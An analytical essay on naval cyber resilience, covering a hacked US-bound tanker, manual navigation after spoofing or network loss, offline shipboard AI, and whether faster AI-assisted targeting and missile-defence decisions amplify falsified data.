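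If an intruder gets through, the crew need known-good backups, which are copies of software and settings from before the intrusion. Suppose a ship makes a copy every day and keeps each one for 30 days. If the intruder entered 90 days ago, all 30 copies may contain the intruder's changes, so the ship also needs an older, tested copy stored offline. Engineers have to isolate the machine during the repair, or another infected machine may corrupt it again. Restoring the old copy also brings back the weakness that let the intruder in, so they have to fix that before they reconnect the machine.

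### The tanker VL Prosperity

On 21 August 2026, a team from the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded a tanker heading for the United States. The team included cyber specialists from both agencies and a vessel inspector. The Coast Guard's statement mentions signs that foreign hackers had compromised the ship's network (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*). The FBI reported a second ship, which a joint team boarded on 24 August (Reuters, in MarineLink, 2026, *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG*). The agencies had no reports of disrupted operations, instability or danger to the crews.

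The Coast Guard did not name the first ship. The head of the maritime security company Dryad Global told Reuters that his firm had confirmed one of the two ships as the *VL Prosperity*, a Liberian-flagged supertanker. The tanker's manager, HMM Ocean Service, told Bloomberg that the Coast Guard had cleared it for normal operations and that a final report was still to come, according to gCaptain's *US Coast Guard and FBI Conduct Cyberattack Probes on Tankers* (2026).

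The evidence that hackers reached the engines is weaker. It comes from unnamed US officials in a later Bloomberg story carried by gCaptain, *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026). They said investigators had found evidence that outsiders had temporary access to the digital propulsion system. It was unclear how long the access lasted, what the hackers could have controlled, and who they were. An intruder with access might be able to read engine temperatures without being able to change the speed.

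Iran's Mehr news agency published the most dramatic account on 20 August, the day before the boarding. It reported that an attack in the Strait of Gibraltar had cut the ship's communications for 30 hours. An unnamed crew member told Mehr that the hackers had also reduced the engine's cooling, increased its speed and disabled a fuel and oil tank. Bloomberg also reported a loss of communications, but no US agency has confirmed the engine-room effects, which are hard to reconcile with the official statements. Martin wrote on 9 October that only Iranian state media had alleged access to propulsion, navigation and cargo systems. This was already out of date for propulsion, because Bloomberg had published the US officials' account four days earlier.

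The case of the *VL Prosperity* suggests how long a diagnosis can take. If Mehr's date of 7 August for the attack is right, two weeks passed before the boarding, and Martin reports that the investigators then spent four days aboard. A warship in a conflict might have to work without the suspect systems for that long, and specialists might not be able to reach it. The *VL Prosperity* is a merchant ship without a combat network, so its case gives no direct evidence about how far an intruder could get in a frigate. The new US rule would not have covered the tanker, which flies a foreign flag. Svante Einarsson, head of cyber security at the ship classification company DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels have other systems to fall back on.

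### Falling back, step by step

Suppose the frigate's crew are still escorting a merchant ship through the strait when they find signs of an intruder on the network that carries the data link and the satellite position. The captain orders them to disconnect both.

The captain must next choose the threshold functions. On this voyage these are steering safely, defending both ships against aircraft and missiles, and talking to the merchant ship. Long-range surveillance and routine reports can wait, and the people who normally handle them can help elsewhere.

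The crew then mark every piece of information still on display with its source and age. A contact that can make 20 knots and was last seen half an hour ago could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large. A symbol left unchanged on the screen hides this uncertainty, so the crew should draw a growing circle around it or delete it.

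Next, the crew builds a local picture from what the ship can observe. It covers less than the shared picture, but the crew can check what is in it. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, describes a false AIS contact that moved like a ship and seemed intended to make a real ship turn away from it and into Iranian waters. The crew recognised the contact as false when radar and binoculars showed nothing there.

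A navigator without satellite positioning can fall back on an inertial navigation system, which measures the ship's accelerations and rotations and adds them up to estimate how far it has moved. The system transmits nothing and needs no outside signal, but its small errors accumulate until the navigator corrects them with a position fix. If it has been taking automatic corrections from a spoofed GNSS receiver, its position may already be false when the navigator begins to rely on it.

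Near land, the navigator can take radar ranges and visual bearings to charted objects. Admiralty (2025), the British publisher of nautical charts, recommends taking manual fixes like these regularly and comparing the charted depth with the depth under the ship. A depth check works well over a sloping seabed but less well over a flat one, where many positions have the same depth.

Far from land, the navigator can fix the ship's position by measuring the heights of stars or the sun with a sextant, but this requires an accurate clock. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a four-second clock error shifts the calculated position by up to one nautical mile east or west. Ships' clocks often take their time from GNSS, so a spoofed signal could corrupt the sextant fix as well unless the navigator has a chronometer set some other way.

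A captain who has no link to headquarters acts on prior intent, which is what the force commander said beforehand about the aim of the operation and what each captain may do alone. The commander might tell the captain to stay with the merchant ship until it clears the strait, fire only in self-defence, and go to a meeting point if contact has not returned by six in the evening. These orders can become outdated while the frigate is out of contact, for example if governments agree a ceasefire, so the commander should set an expiry time for the most dangerous permissions.

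When the network seems clean, the crew readmit one source at a time and compare it with the local picture before the software merges the two. Some contacts will appear twice. If all five of the frigate's contacts are six miles west of where the force shows them, one side probably has its own position wrong, and a radar fix on a charted headland can show which. If four match and one is six miles out, the crew should examine that track. They also need to recognise the frigate's own old reports, which may come back looking like new sightings.

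### Six miles out after six hours

A navigator who can get no fix at all has to rely on dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading, its speed and the time elapsed. Many speed logs measure movement through the water, so they do not register a current that carries the ship along with the water. An unnoticed current of one knot puts the estimated position 6 nautical miles out after six hours.

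Other errors matter less over that time. At 15 knots the ship covers 90 miles in six hours. A compass error of one degree moves the estimate sideways by 90 × sin 1°, or 1.6 miles, and a speed log that is 2 per cent wrong adds 1.8 miles. If the three errors are independent, their typical combined size is

√(6² + 1.6² + 1.8²) = 6.5 miles

so a better compass would hardly help, but a good estimate of the current would.

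A position six miles out is still good enough for some decisions.

| Decision | Good enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steer for a port 600 miles away | Yes | The course is wrong by about half a degree at most, and later fixes can correct it |
| Avoid a ship on radar | Yes | Radar measures the other ship from the frigate itself |
| Meet another ship in open sea | Usually | Either can find the other by radar |
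| Stay out of a state's 12-mile territorial waters | With a margin | The navigator must plan to stay at least 18 miles off |
| Give another ship the coordinates of a target | No | The target's position is out by the same six miles |
| Follow a cleared channel through a minefield | No | The channel may be much narrower than the error |

The navigator can also work backwards from the decision. If the ship can tolerate an error *E*, a fix has an error *f* and the current is *c*, the longest safe time between fixes is

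T = (E − f)/c

If the navigator can tolerate a position error of two miles, fixes are accurate to within one mile, and the current runs at one knot, the navigator needs a fix every hour. Coastal landmarks can provide hourly fixes, but stars usually cannot, because the navigator has to see both the star and the horizon, which is normally possible only at twilight. Over a ten-hour night, the same current would move the ship ten miles.

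Admiralty also advises crews to look for a significant difference between the dead-reckoned and GNSS positions. This is a good test for a sudden jump in the GNSS position, but slow spoofing can look like the effect of a current. The crew need to check their position against a landmark, a depth or a star to tell the two apart.

### Silence by choice

Navies had reasons to practise working with less data long before anyone could hack a ship. Under emission control, a ship limits or stops its own radar and radio transmissions so that an opponent cannot use them to find it. Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* lists emission control, satellite geometry, enemy interference and broken equipment among the reasons a ship may lose its communications.

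An opponent can often detect a ship's radar from well beyond the distance at which that radar could detect the opponent. A radar pulse has to travel to the target and back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. The opponent's receiver picks up the pulse after a one-way trip, so the strength of the intercepted pulse falls only with the square. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength, but the intercepted pulse only to a quarter.

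A silent frigate can still use its cameras and lookouts, intercept other ships' transmissions, and receive messages that need no reply. These sources mostly give a contact's direction but not its distance, so the crew have to watch how the bearing changes over time. Switching on the radar would give the distance at once but could reveal the ship. If the captain allows one sweep every 15 minutes, a 20-knot contact can move five miles between sweeps. That may be acceptable for following a distant tanker but not for a boat that might attack, so the interval should depend on what the crew need to decide.

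Emission control only partly prepares a crew for a cyberattack. A silent crew normally trust the information they still receive, but a crew under attack may not be able to. A silent ship can also keep navigating by satellite, because receiving GNSS signals does not reveal the ship, and it may depend on them more with its radar off. Radar would often have exposed a false position, so an opponent who spoofs GNSS around a silent frigate can force the captain to choose between transmitting to check the position and sailing on without a check.

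Uncrewed vessels have the same problem without a crew to interpret what they detect. The U.S. Naval Institute argued in 2023 that drones at sea will have to carry out longer, more complicated tasks without radio transmissions, so their onboard systems will need to process more sensor data and classify more threats.

### AI that works without a link

Babick's July 2026 article for the Center for International Maritime Security applies similar reasoning to AI aboard a destroyer. Babick, a retired naval officer, writes for the executive officer (XO), the ship's second-in-command. His basic demand is that the software run on the ship's own approved hardware and work fully offline. He also wants it to show which data led to a recommendation and how uncertain the recommendation is, and to measurably reduce the crew's workload without destabilizing the ship's networks. If the software fails, he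 wants watchstanders to notice before the failure becomes dangerous.

He has modest jobs in mind for the software. It would look for patterns in maintenance records, summarise logs, help with training and find the right emergency procedure during a fire or flood. It should take procedures only from approved documents, because following a plausible but invented one in a smoke-filled compartment could be deadly.

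He worries most about sailors losing software they have grown used to. Before installing a tool, he would ask whether a manual process exists, whether watchstanders can work without the tool, and whether knowledge has moved from the crew to the tool. He cites the precedent of celestial navigation, a skill that he says GPS eroded within a generation and that the Navy is still trying to recover.

Babick works for EdgeRunner, which develops AI that runs without a network connection, so he has a commercial interest in his first demand. The demand is still reasonable, because software that needs a distant data centre is no use to a ship that has lost its satellite link or is keeping radio silence. But working offline "without degradation" is possible only for some jobs. A tool that reads the ship's own engine logs can work as well at sea as in harbour, whereas one that assesses threats will get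 worse as its intelligence ages, and should display the date of its latest data. Running a model locally also does not fix any tampering done before the ship sailed, and engineers ashore cannot correct it while the link is down.

Making software fail loudly is the hardest demand to meet. A program can sound an alarm when it crashes or loses a sensor, but it may not detect that a confident answer is wrong. Babick warns that such models can fail silently, and that a maintenance model trained on peacetime voyages may give dangerous advice when a ship runs its engines hard in combat. The crew could catch some of these errors by regularly testing the software on cases with known answers. They could also switch it off for a whole watch and measure how much slower or less accurate their work becomes.

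### Whether manual working is enough

Harding reports that international merchant shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation because of the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. In interviews reported by News Arena India, mariners said that they seldom practise celestial navigation and often have no paper charts aboard.

The older methods can work when the problem is obvious. During Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, the supertanker *Nissos Nikouria* vanished from its navigation screen in the Persian Gulf, while its managers ashore saw its position shown as a hilltop near an Iranian gas field. The captain knew immediately what had happened, according to Bloomberg Government's *Electronic Warfare Crashes Global Shipping’s Navigation Systems* (2025). A specialist quoted by The Mission to Seafarers thinks most watchkeepers are managing well, provided they prepare before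 entering an area of known interference.

Traffic makes navigation harder because other ships' AIS positions may be false too. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* reports more than 100 untracked vessels moving through the strait. A merchant captain told Al-Monitor (2026) that ships have become so large that crews need electronic help to steer them.

No navy seems to have published timed results from exercises in which a warship's crew lost its networks, so it is hard to say how well crews would cope. Some simple calculations show where the limits might be.

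Crew size limits how many contacts a ship can track by hand. If one sailor needs 30 seconds to plot a contact, and each contact needs a new plot every three minutes, that sailor can follow six contacts. Following 200 would take 34 sailors, or 68 in two shifts, which is a large part of a modern frigate's crew. With two plotters on watch, the ship can follow only 12 contacts, so somebody must choose which 12. Fatigue reduces the number further. Babick describes watchstanders who work six hours on and six off for weeks at a time, even when they have all their equipment.

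Practice is also limited. The US rule for commercial ships requires two cybersecurity drills and one larger exercise a year, and the exercise may be a tabletop discussion. If the drills are six months apart, a sailor on a four-month contract has a one-in-three chance of missing both. A drill can satisfy the rule without anyone navigating by hand. A navy can train its crews more often, but time spent on sextants and paper plots leaves less time for other work, and the skills fade if the crew practise only once before a deployment.

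Modern weapons leave the least time for plotting. A radar 25 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from no more than about 16 nautical miles (30 kilometres) away, because the curve of the Earth hides it at longer ranges. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 100 seconds, and one travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers it in 30. A sailor who takes 30 seconds to plot a position would finish the first one just as the faster missile arrived, but would need two to work out its course and speed.

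Manual working is a realistic fallback for navigation because a ship moving at 15 knots takes 24 minutes to cover six nautical miles. Crews can also track a few slow surface contacts by hand. Manual working cannot replace automated missile defence, which needs another machine as its fallback, such as a radar and a close-in gun that share no network with the suspect equipment.

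## Does faster processing make bad data more dangerous?

A ship needs machines to defend it against missiles because people are too slow. Navies also want machines to speed up other work, such as ranking contacts, planning operations and choosing targets ashore. Speed could make false data more harmful in that work. The argument for this has four premises.

1. An automated chain passes on an error as fast as it works.
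2. Finding the error does not speed up in proportion.
3. Nobody can undo some of the actions that follow.
4. An opponent can choose when to introduce the error.

If all four hold, then beyond some point a faster chain raises the expected loss.

### Rate times delay

Suppose a false entry gets into the frigate's picture and the crew find it after a delay *D*. If the decision support system issues recommendations at a rate *r*, and all of them draw on the false entry, the number affected is

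N = rD

A system that makes ten recommendations an hour will make 20 during a two-hour delay. At a hundred an hour, it will make 200, unless the crew cut the delay to 12 minutes, which brings the number back to 20.

An opponent who can choose when an error occurs can do more damage than these averages suggest. A ship might handle ten recommendations an hour for 23 hours and 200 in the hour when it comes under attack. A half-hour error would affect about nine recommendations on average if it occurred at a random time, but 100 if it occurred during the attack.

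To turn this number into a loss, let *i* be the share of affected recommendations that lead to an irreversible outcome and *c* the average harm from each such outcome. The expected loss from one error is then rDic, which grows in proportion to the rate. But a faster system also prevents losses, for instance by catching a real attack that a slower system would miss. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that each increase in speed brings less benefit than the one before.

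Faster processing often makes bad data more dangerous, because the possible loss keeps growing after the benefit has levelled off. If 120 new contacts appear every hour, a system that assesses ten an hour misses most of them, and one that assesses 120 covers them all. One that assesses 1,000 mostly repeats itself, which adds little benefit. In a mass missile attack, though, a ship might benefit from more speed than any system can provide, so this argument for slowing down would not apply.

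### The naval case for speed

Supporters of faster decisions usually start from the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A pilot observes the situation, interprets it using experience (orients), decides, acts, and then observes the result. The slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd developed the idea from air combat in Korea, where American F-86 pilots did much better than their opponents in MiG-15s, although the two aircraft performed similarly. He credited the Americans' clearer view from the cockpit, quicker changes of manoeuvre and better training.

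*Cognifying the OODA Loop* (Szeligowski, 2018), a student paper by a serving naval officer at the US Naval War College, applied this to ships. Sensors now collect more than a crew can interpret, so Szeligowski wanted AI to help with orienting and deciding. He cites the Naval Battle of Guadalcanal in 1942 as a warning. Several American ships detected the approaching Japanese by radar, but Admiral Callaghan distrusted radar and lost time trying to reconcile it with what he could see. Szeligowski also argues that software would have noticed that the airliner approaching the *Vincennes* was climbing, and would have corrected the captain's mistaken belief.

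In both examples, the commander needed to better understand data already aboard ships in his force. Szeligowski himself says that people oversimplify Boyd, and that orientation matters more than speed around the loop. If the data are false, a faster crew only acts on the false picture sooner. He also treats submariners' habit of trusting only raw data as an obstacle to adopting AI, but that habit would be one of a crew's few defences against an opponent who had tampered with the software.

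Simple methods can also save time. In the Second World War, British controllers used a rule called the Tizzy angle to set a fighter's course towards a bomber. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, report that it saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. The rule could not make up for missing data. Goldman and Grossman call today's rush to deploy AI "the wrong race" and would rather armed forces competed on how well they collect, analyse and use data.

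Acting Secretary Hung Cao made speed official US Navy policy in July 2026 when he signed the *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy promises "faster, better decisions" and moves decisions about risk to the lowest level (U.S. Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). In the foreword, Cao calls speed "the decisive variable in maintaining dominance" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*).

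The strategy sets out a five-step cycle. Ships and weapons collect data automatically, and networks carry it to where people can use it. Software then applies security markings and access rules, analysts and engineers build models, and the fleet receives the resulting software update, tactic or automated capability. The results supply data for the next cycle. The main measure of success is "mean time to effect", which The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes as the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Navy CTO*, that he wanted to shrink the OODA loop to "infinitesimally small numbers".

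Much of this speed is for learning between battles rather than deciding during them. If an opponent uses the same forgery once a day and the Navy needs 30 days to send out a fix, the forgery can work 30 times, compared with three times if the fix takes three days. Some of the delays the Navy wants to remove also do nothing to expose false data. For example, people consult security classification guides to check who may see a report, which doesn't test whether the report is true. In 2025 the Navy's data chief told Breaking Defense that sharing could not work in real time if people had to read these guides first.

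Other delays do help expose false data. The Navy's strategy repeats a sentence from a January memorandum by the Department of War (2026): "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to look for a backdoor. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the strategy also creates an AI War Council, which will approve wartime changes to data sharing and AI deployment in advance. Advance approval could also cover rules for disconnecting or rolling back a suspect system, but the Navy's announcement does not mention any.

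Mean time to effect counts a wrong response as much as a right one, so the Navy could also measure the average time to discover and reverse a wrong response. If the time to effect fell from ten days to one while the time to reversal stayed at 20 days, the Navy would know it was making mistakes faster than it was correcting them.

### The critics

In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a chapter published in May 2026, Watson accepts that faster decisions bring an advantage but argues that "speed must be governed". Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software combines satellite images, radar returns and radio emissions from near a contested strait and reports signs of a missile deployment. Other software repositions missile defences and prepares options for a strike. Political leaders receive the options, with confidence scores, within minutes, while it is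 still uncertain who is doing what. Watson warns that small data errors could spread quickly through such networks.

Whether an error grows in this way depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is 1.2 times as large as the move that provoked it, the tenth response is about six times as large as the first move. At 0.8 times, the tenth response is about a tenth as large. Faster software reaches either result sooner, so it leaves leaders less time to interrupt an escalation but does not cause one. Watson offers no data on which case is more likely.

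Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, similarly argues that AI may amplify errors and accelerate crises. He wants people to verify lethal actions and independent boards to investigate failures. His evidence is a table of seven cases in which he says automation or AI contributed to harm. One is the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which he attributes to wrong coordinates from an aircraft's targeting system. Those coordinates would have been equally wrong in a slower attack. The table does not compare fast and slow decisions, so it cannot show that speed made any of the errors worse.

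The two critics want people to keep control, but in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras doubt that people can. They predict that officers who cannot keep up will approve recommendations in batches, defer to the software or change its settings without permission. They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli program that suggests bombing targets, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". Hill and Gerras conclude that armed forces will probably end up letting machines make lethal decisions.

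If software makes 100 recommendations an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each, the officer can check only 30 an hour. After the first hour, 70 are waiting, and the newest will wait another two hours and 20 minutes. To keep up, the officer could spend only 36 seconds on each. Removing the officer would clear the backlog but also remove a check, and Hill and Gerras do not show that the software would make fewer mistakes when an opponent is feeding it false data. The navy could instead send the officer only the recommendations that lead to irreversible actions. If those were a quarter of the total, the officer could check them all at two minutes each.

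### How far each premise holds

People can pass on errors quickly too. On the *Vincennes*, a false report that the airliner was descending reached the captain within seconds, without any automation. An automated chain can contain tests that stop errors, so the first premise applies only to errors that pass those tests.

The main objection to the second premise is that machines can also check data faster. A computer can reject an impossible speed or a bad signature almost at once, and a faster processor can do this for more contacts. But computing is only part of the delay in finding a subtler error. Suppose a slow false drift in the ship's position takes two hours to discover. For the first 90 minutes no landmark is within radar range, then computing takes 20 minutes and the crew takes ten to decide what the mismatch means. Computing ten times faster reduces the total to 102 minutes. At 100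 recommendations an hour, 170 would still rest on the false position. The crew would gain far more by finding a landmark earlier.

Faster work can also make an existing check look slow. The Decoder mentions a Navy AI program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If a person spends eight hours reviewing the plan, the review's share of the total time rises from about 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Anyone trying to save more time will try to shorten the review first, even though it is no slower than before.

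One objection to the third premise is that many actions are reversible. If only 5 per cent of 200 affected recommendations lead to irreversible acts, the relevant number is ten. But an action that one ship can reverse can still have permanent effects elsewhere. The frigate can withdraw a false track from the shared picture in a second, but another ship may already have fired at it.

The fourth premise holds only if the opponent can prepare a forgery that will still suit the situation when it arrives. A force that moves and changes its methods quickly makes this harder. But an opponent who has already planted a backdoor needs less preparation and can wait for a busy moment.

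### A missile at 30 kilometres

In missile defence, delay itself can kill. The greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar at height h₁ can detect a missile at height h₂, both in metres, is about

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

This gives 4.12 × (5 + 2.24), or about 30 kilometres, for the low-flying missile described earlier, with the missile at a height of 5 metres and the radar at 25 metres. A missile travelling at 306 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 97 seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres a second takes about 35 seconds.

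How much of that time should the ship spend making sure? The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a method in the 1940s for gathering just enough evidence. Each radar look yields a score, the logarithm of how much more likely the measurement would be from a missile than from something harmless. The computer adds up the scores and stops when the total crosses one of two limits. If α is the acceptable chance of calling a harmless contact a missile, and β the acceptable chance of missing a real one, the limits are approximately

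- declare a missile at ln((1 − β)/α)
- declare the contact harmless at ln(β/(1 − α))

With α at 1 per cent and β at 5 per cent, the upper limit is ln 95, or 4.55, and the lower limit is −2.99. If each look at a real missile adds 0.9 on average, the total reaches the upper limit after about five looks. The test can end sooner if the evidence is clear and takes longer if it is mixed. For the same error rates, a test with a fixed number of looks would need more looks than this one needs on average.

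At four seconds each, five looks take 20 seconds, which is 21 per cent of the time available against the slower missile and 57 per cent against the faster one. The crew can't use all of the available time to decide, because the ship's interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If the interceptor has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship and averages 800 metres a second, the crew have about 75 seconds to decide against the slower missile and 23 against the faster one. The same five looks then use 27 per cent of their decision time in the slower case and 87 per cent in the faster.

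Greater certainty requires more looks. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about eight looks, or 32 seconds. The ship has time for that against the slower missile but not against the faster one. A better radar that took one look a second would need only eight seconds. Here faster processing makes the decision safer, provided that each look adds new evidence.

Earlier warning would save more time than any processor on the ship could. An aircraft at 7,500 metres can detect the same missile from up to about 366 kilometres away. If the missile starts that far out, the crew have 20 minutes against the slower missile and seven against the faster one. But the warning reaches the ship by data link, so the crew gain time by relying on a source they cannot inspect.

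### Looking again at a falsified source

Wald's test assumes that the looks are honest. If an opponent is feeding the radar a convincing false missile, every look will seem to confirm it. Let *s* be the probability that somebody is forging a missile when none is there, and let each look add 0.9 as before. If the forgery is perfect, the odds that the missile is real should rise after *n* looks by a factor of only

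K = 1/(s + (1 − s)e^(−0.9n))

Software that ignores the possibility of forgery multiplies the odds by e^(0.9n). With *s* at 5 per cent, the two factors soon diverge.

| Looks | Factor if the software assumes honest data | Factor allowing for a 5% chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 17 |
| 10 | 8,100 | 20 |
| 20 | 66 million | 20 |

The correct factor can never exceed 1/s, which is 20 here. The early looks help rule out ordinary noise. Later looks raise the software's estimate of the probability of a missile but add almost no information, because a real missile and a good forgery would look the same. If the odds against a missile were 100 to 1 beforehand, the software puts the probability at 99 per cent after ten looks, when it should be about 17 per cent.

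Wald's upper limit requires the evidence to favor a conclusion by a factor of 95. The source can provide that much support only if the chance of forgery is below about 1 in 95, however many looks the radar takes. If the data are forged, a faster radar produces false certainty sooner. To get past the limit, the crew need a source that the same forger probably could not have falsified.

### When to wait

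The choice between firing and checking depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a missile, *F* the harm from shooting down something harmless, and *M* the harm from failing to engage a real missile in time. If the captain can only fire or hold fire, the rule is the same as for acting on an alarm. The captain should fire when the odds of a missile exceed F divided by M, which means

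p > F/(F + M)

A further check offers a third choice. Suppose it clears a share *k* of harmless contacts, wrongly clears a share *b* of missiles, and takes long enough to raise the chance that a real missile gets through by Δ. Checking first is better than firing at once if

(1 − p)kF > p[b + (1 − b)Δ]M

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm from wrongly clearing a missile or engaging it too late.

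Suppose the contact has a 50 per cent chance of being a missile, missing a missile is five times as bad as attacking a harmless contact, and the check clears 90 per cent of harmless contacts and 5 per cent of missiles. The crew should then check first if waiting adds less than about 14 percentage points to the risk. In eight seconds the slower missile travels 2.4 kilometres and the faster one 6.8. If waiting adds 3 percentage points for the slower missile and 25 for the faster one, the crew should check first in the slower case and fire immediately in the faster one.

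When contacts are forged, the share *k* that a check clears depends on where the new evidence comes from. Looking at the falsified radar again clears none of them, so *k* is zero and waiting only adds risk. Checking a camera could justify the same eight-second wait, because the camera would show an empty sky. Before waiting, the crew should therefore ask whether any result of the check would change their decision.

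### Pauses, scaled checks and reversible steps

The simplest safeguard is a fixed pause before every automated action. A 30-second pause would use 31 per cent of the time available against the slower missile and 86 per cent against the faster one. It would also delay harmless tasks needlessly, and an opponent who learned its length could plan around it. The pause would not expose a false track unless someone used it to gather new evidence. However, tired people find a fixed pause easy to follow, so it could be useful ashore, where a planner has hours.

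Navies could instead scale the check to how hard the action is to undo.

| Action | Can the crew undo it? | Reasonable check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Move a contact up the threat list | Yes, at once | None |
| Turn a camera towards it | Yes | None |
| Alter course | Usually, if there is room | Radar picture of nearby ships |
| Launch decoys | No, but they rarely hurt anyone | One credible detection |
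| Launch an interceptor | No | A second, separate source if time allows |
| Strike a building ashore | No | Recent images and a search of all relevant records |

This focuses people's time on the worst mistakes, but somebody has to classify the actions correctly in advance. The table also cannot be a rigid rule. Requiring two sources before launching an interceptor would leave a ship defenceless against a real missile that only one source detected, so the captain needs authority to waive the requirement when waiting would be too dangerous.

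The crew can avoid part of the choice by starting with reversible steps. While the computer takes its five looks, they can sound the alarm, turn the ship so that more weapons can fire, and prepare an interceptor without launching it. If preparation takes 15 seconds and runs alongside the 20 seconds of looks, the ship is ready to fire after 20 seconds instead of 35. Against the faster missile, the 15 seconds saved could determine whether the ship fires at all.

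These steps also carry risks. An opponent can send repeated false contacts until the crew are exhausted or the decoys run out. In Watson's crisis, moving missile defences is reversible, but the other side could read it as preparation for an attack. Switching on a weapon's guidance radar may have the same effect. For a single ship facing a fast missile, early preparation seems clearly worth these risks. In a tense peacetime encounter, commanders may do better to begin with steps the other side cannot see.

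### Evidence from combat

The fullest recent evidence about checks and speed comes from a planned strike on land. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit a primary school in Minab. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the strike killed over 150 civilians, most of them children. The military allegedly relied on outdated information showing the school as part of a base, and one analyst had raised concerns about that assessment as early as 2019, according to the letter.

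A CNN report carried by KEYT, a California television station, refers to a supposed Iranian naval base and says the failures went back years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets contained repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The software had flagged the old intelligence quickly enough, but officials chose not to wait for it to be verified.

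Accounts differ on how far AI was responsible for the strike on the Iranian school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the Maven Smart System combined data from many sources, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them and suggested how to attack. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Human reviewers would have looked at the targets in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt this one. A Lawfare article blames a deeply flawed targeting process. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review cited overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts. In early July the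 Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had released no formal findings.

Nobody falsified the Minab data, and the public evidence does not establish that a slower system would have spared the school. The evidence does support a modified form of the second premise, that people under pressure to move quickly may skip a check that works. The case also shows that a delay can do little harm, since a building does not move and commanders could have left one doubtful target off the first day's list without postponing the rest. Faster machines might have helped. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. At one second per target, a computer could check 1,000 targets in 17 minutes.

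Maven's past accuracy is another reason to count errors as well as output. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. An analyst who identified 50 objects an hour with 84 per cent accuracy would make eight mistakes an hour, while a system ten times as fast with 60 per cent accuracy would make 200. The software may have improved a great deal since those figures were published.

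Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that the speed and polish of such systems can create an illusion of understanding. He is writing about false material online, and he also wants machines to help detect it because people alone could not keep up with the volume. He offers no measurements. His remedy combines automated filtering with first-hand human observation. Work on a frigate is divided in the same way, since software can check every track and a lookout can check a few independently.

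Combat evidence also supports speed. In the foreword, Cao credits US naval forces with defeating hundreds of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles from Iran and its allies in 2026. Crews could hardly have done that by hand, although the figure does not separate the contributions of new AI and older automated defences. The *Stark* and the *Gettysburg* show the dangers of waiting and of haste, respectively, but neither ship was facing falsified data.

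A navy could test the argument directly in a simulator by showing many crews the same false track, varying how fast their software made recommendations, and counting the irreversible actions each crew took before finding the error. For some crews, the scenario would also need to include tracks of real missiles, so that the trial measured the harm from waiting too. No navy seems to have published such an experiment, and the point at which extra speed does more harm than good remains unmeasured.
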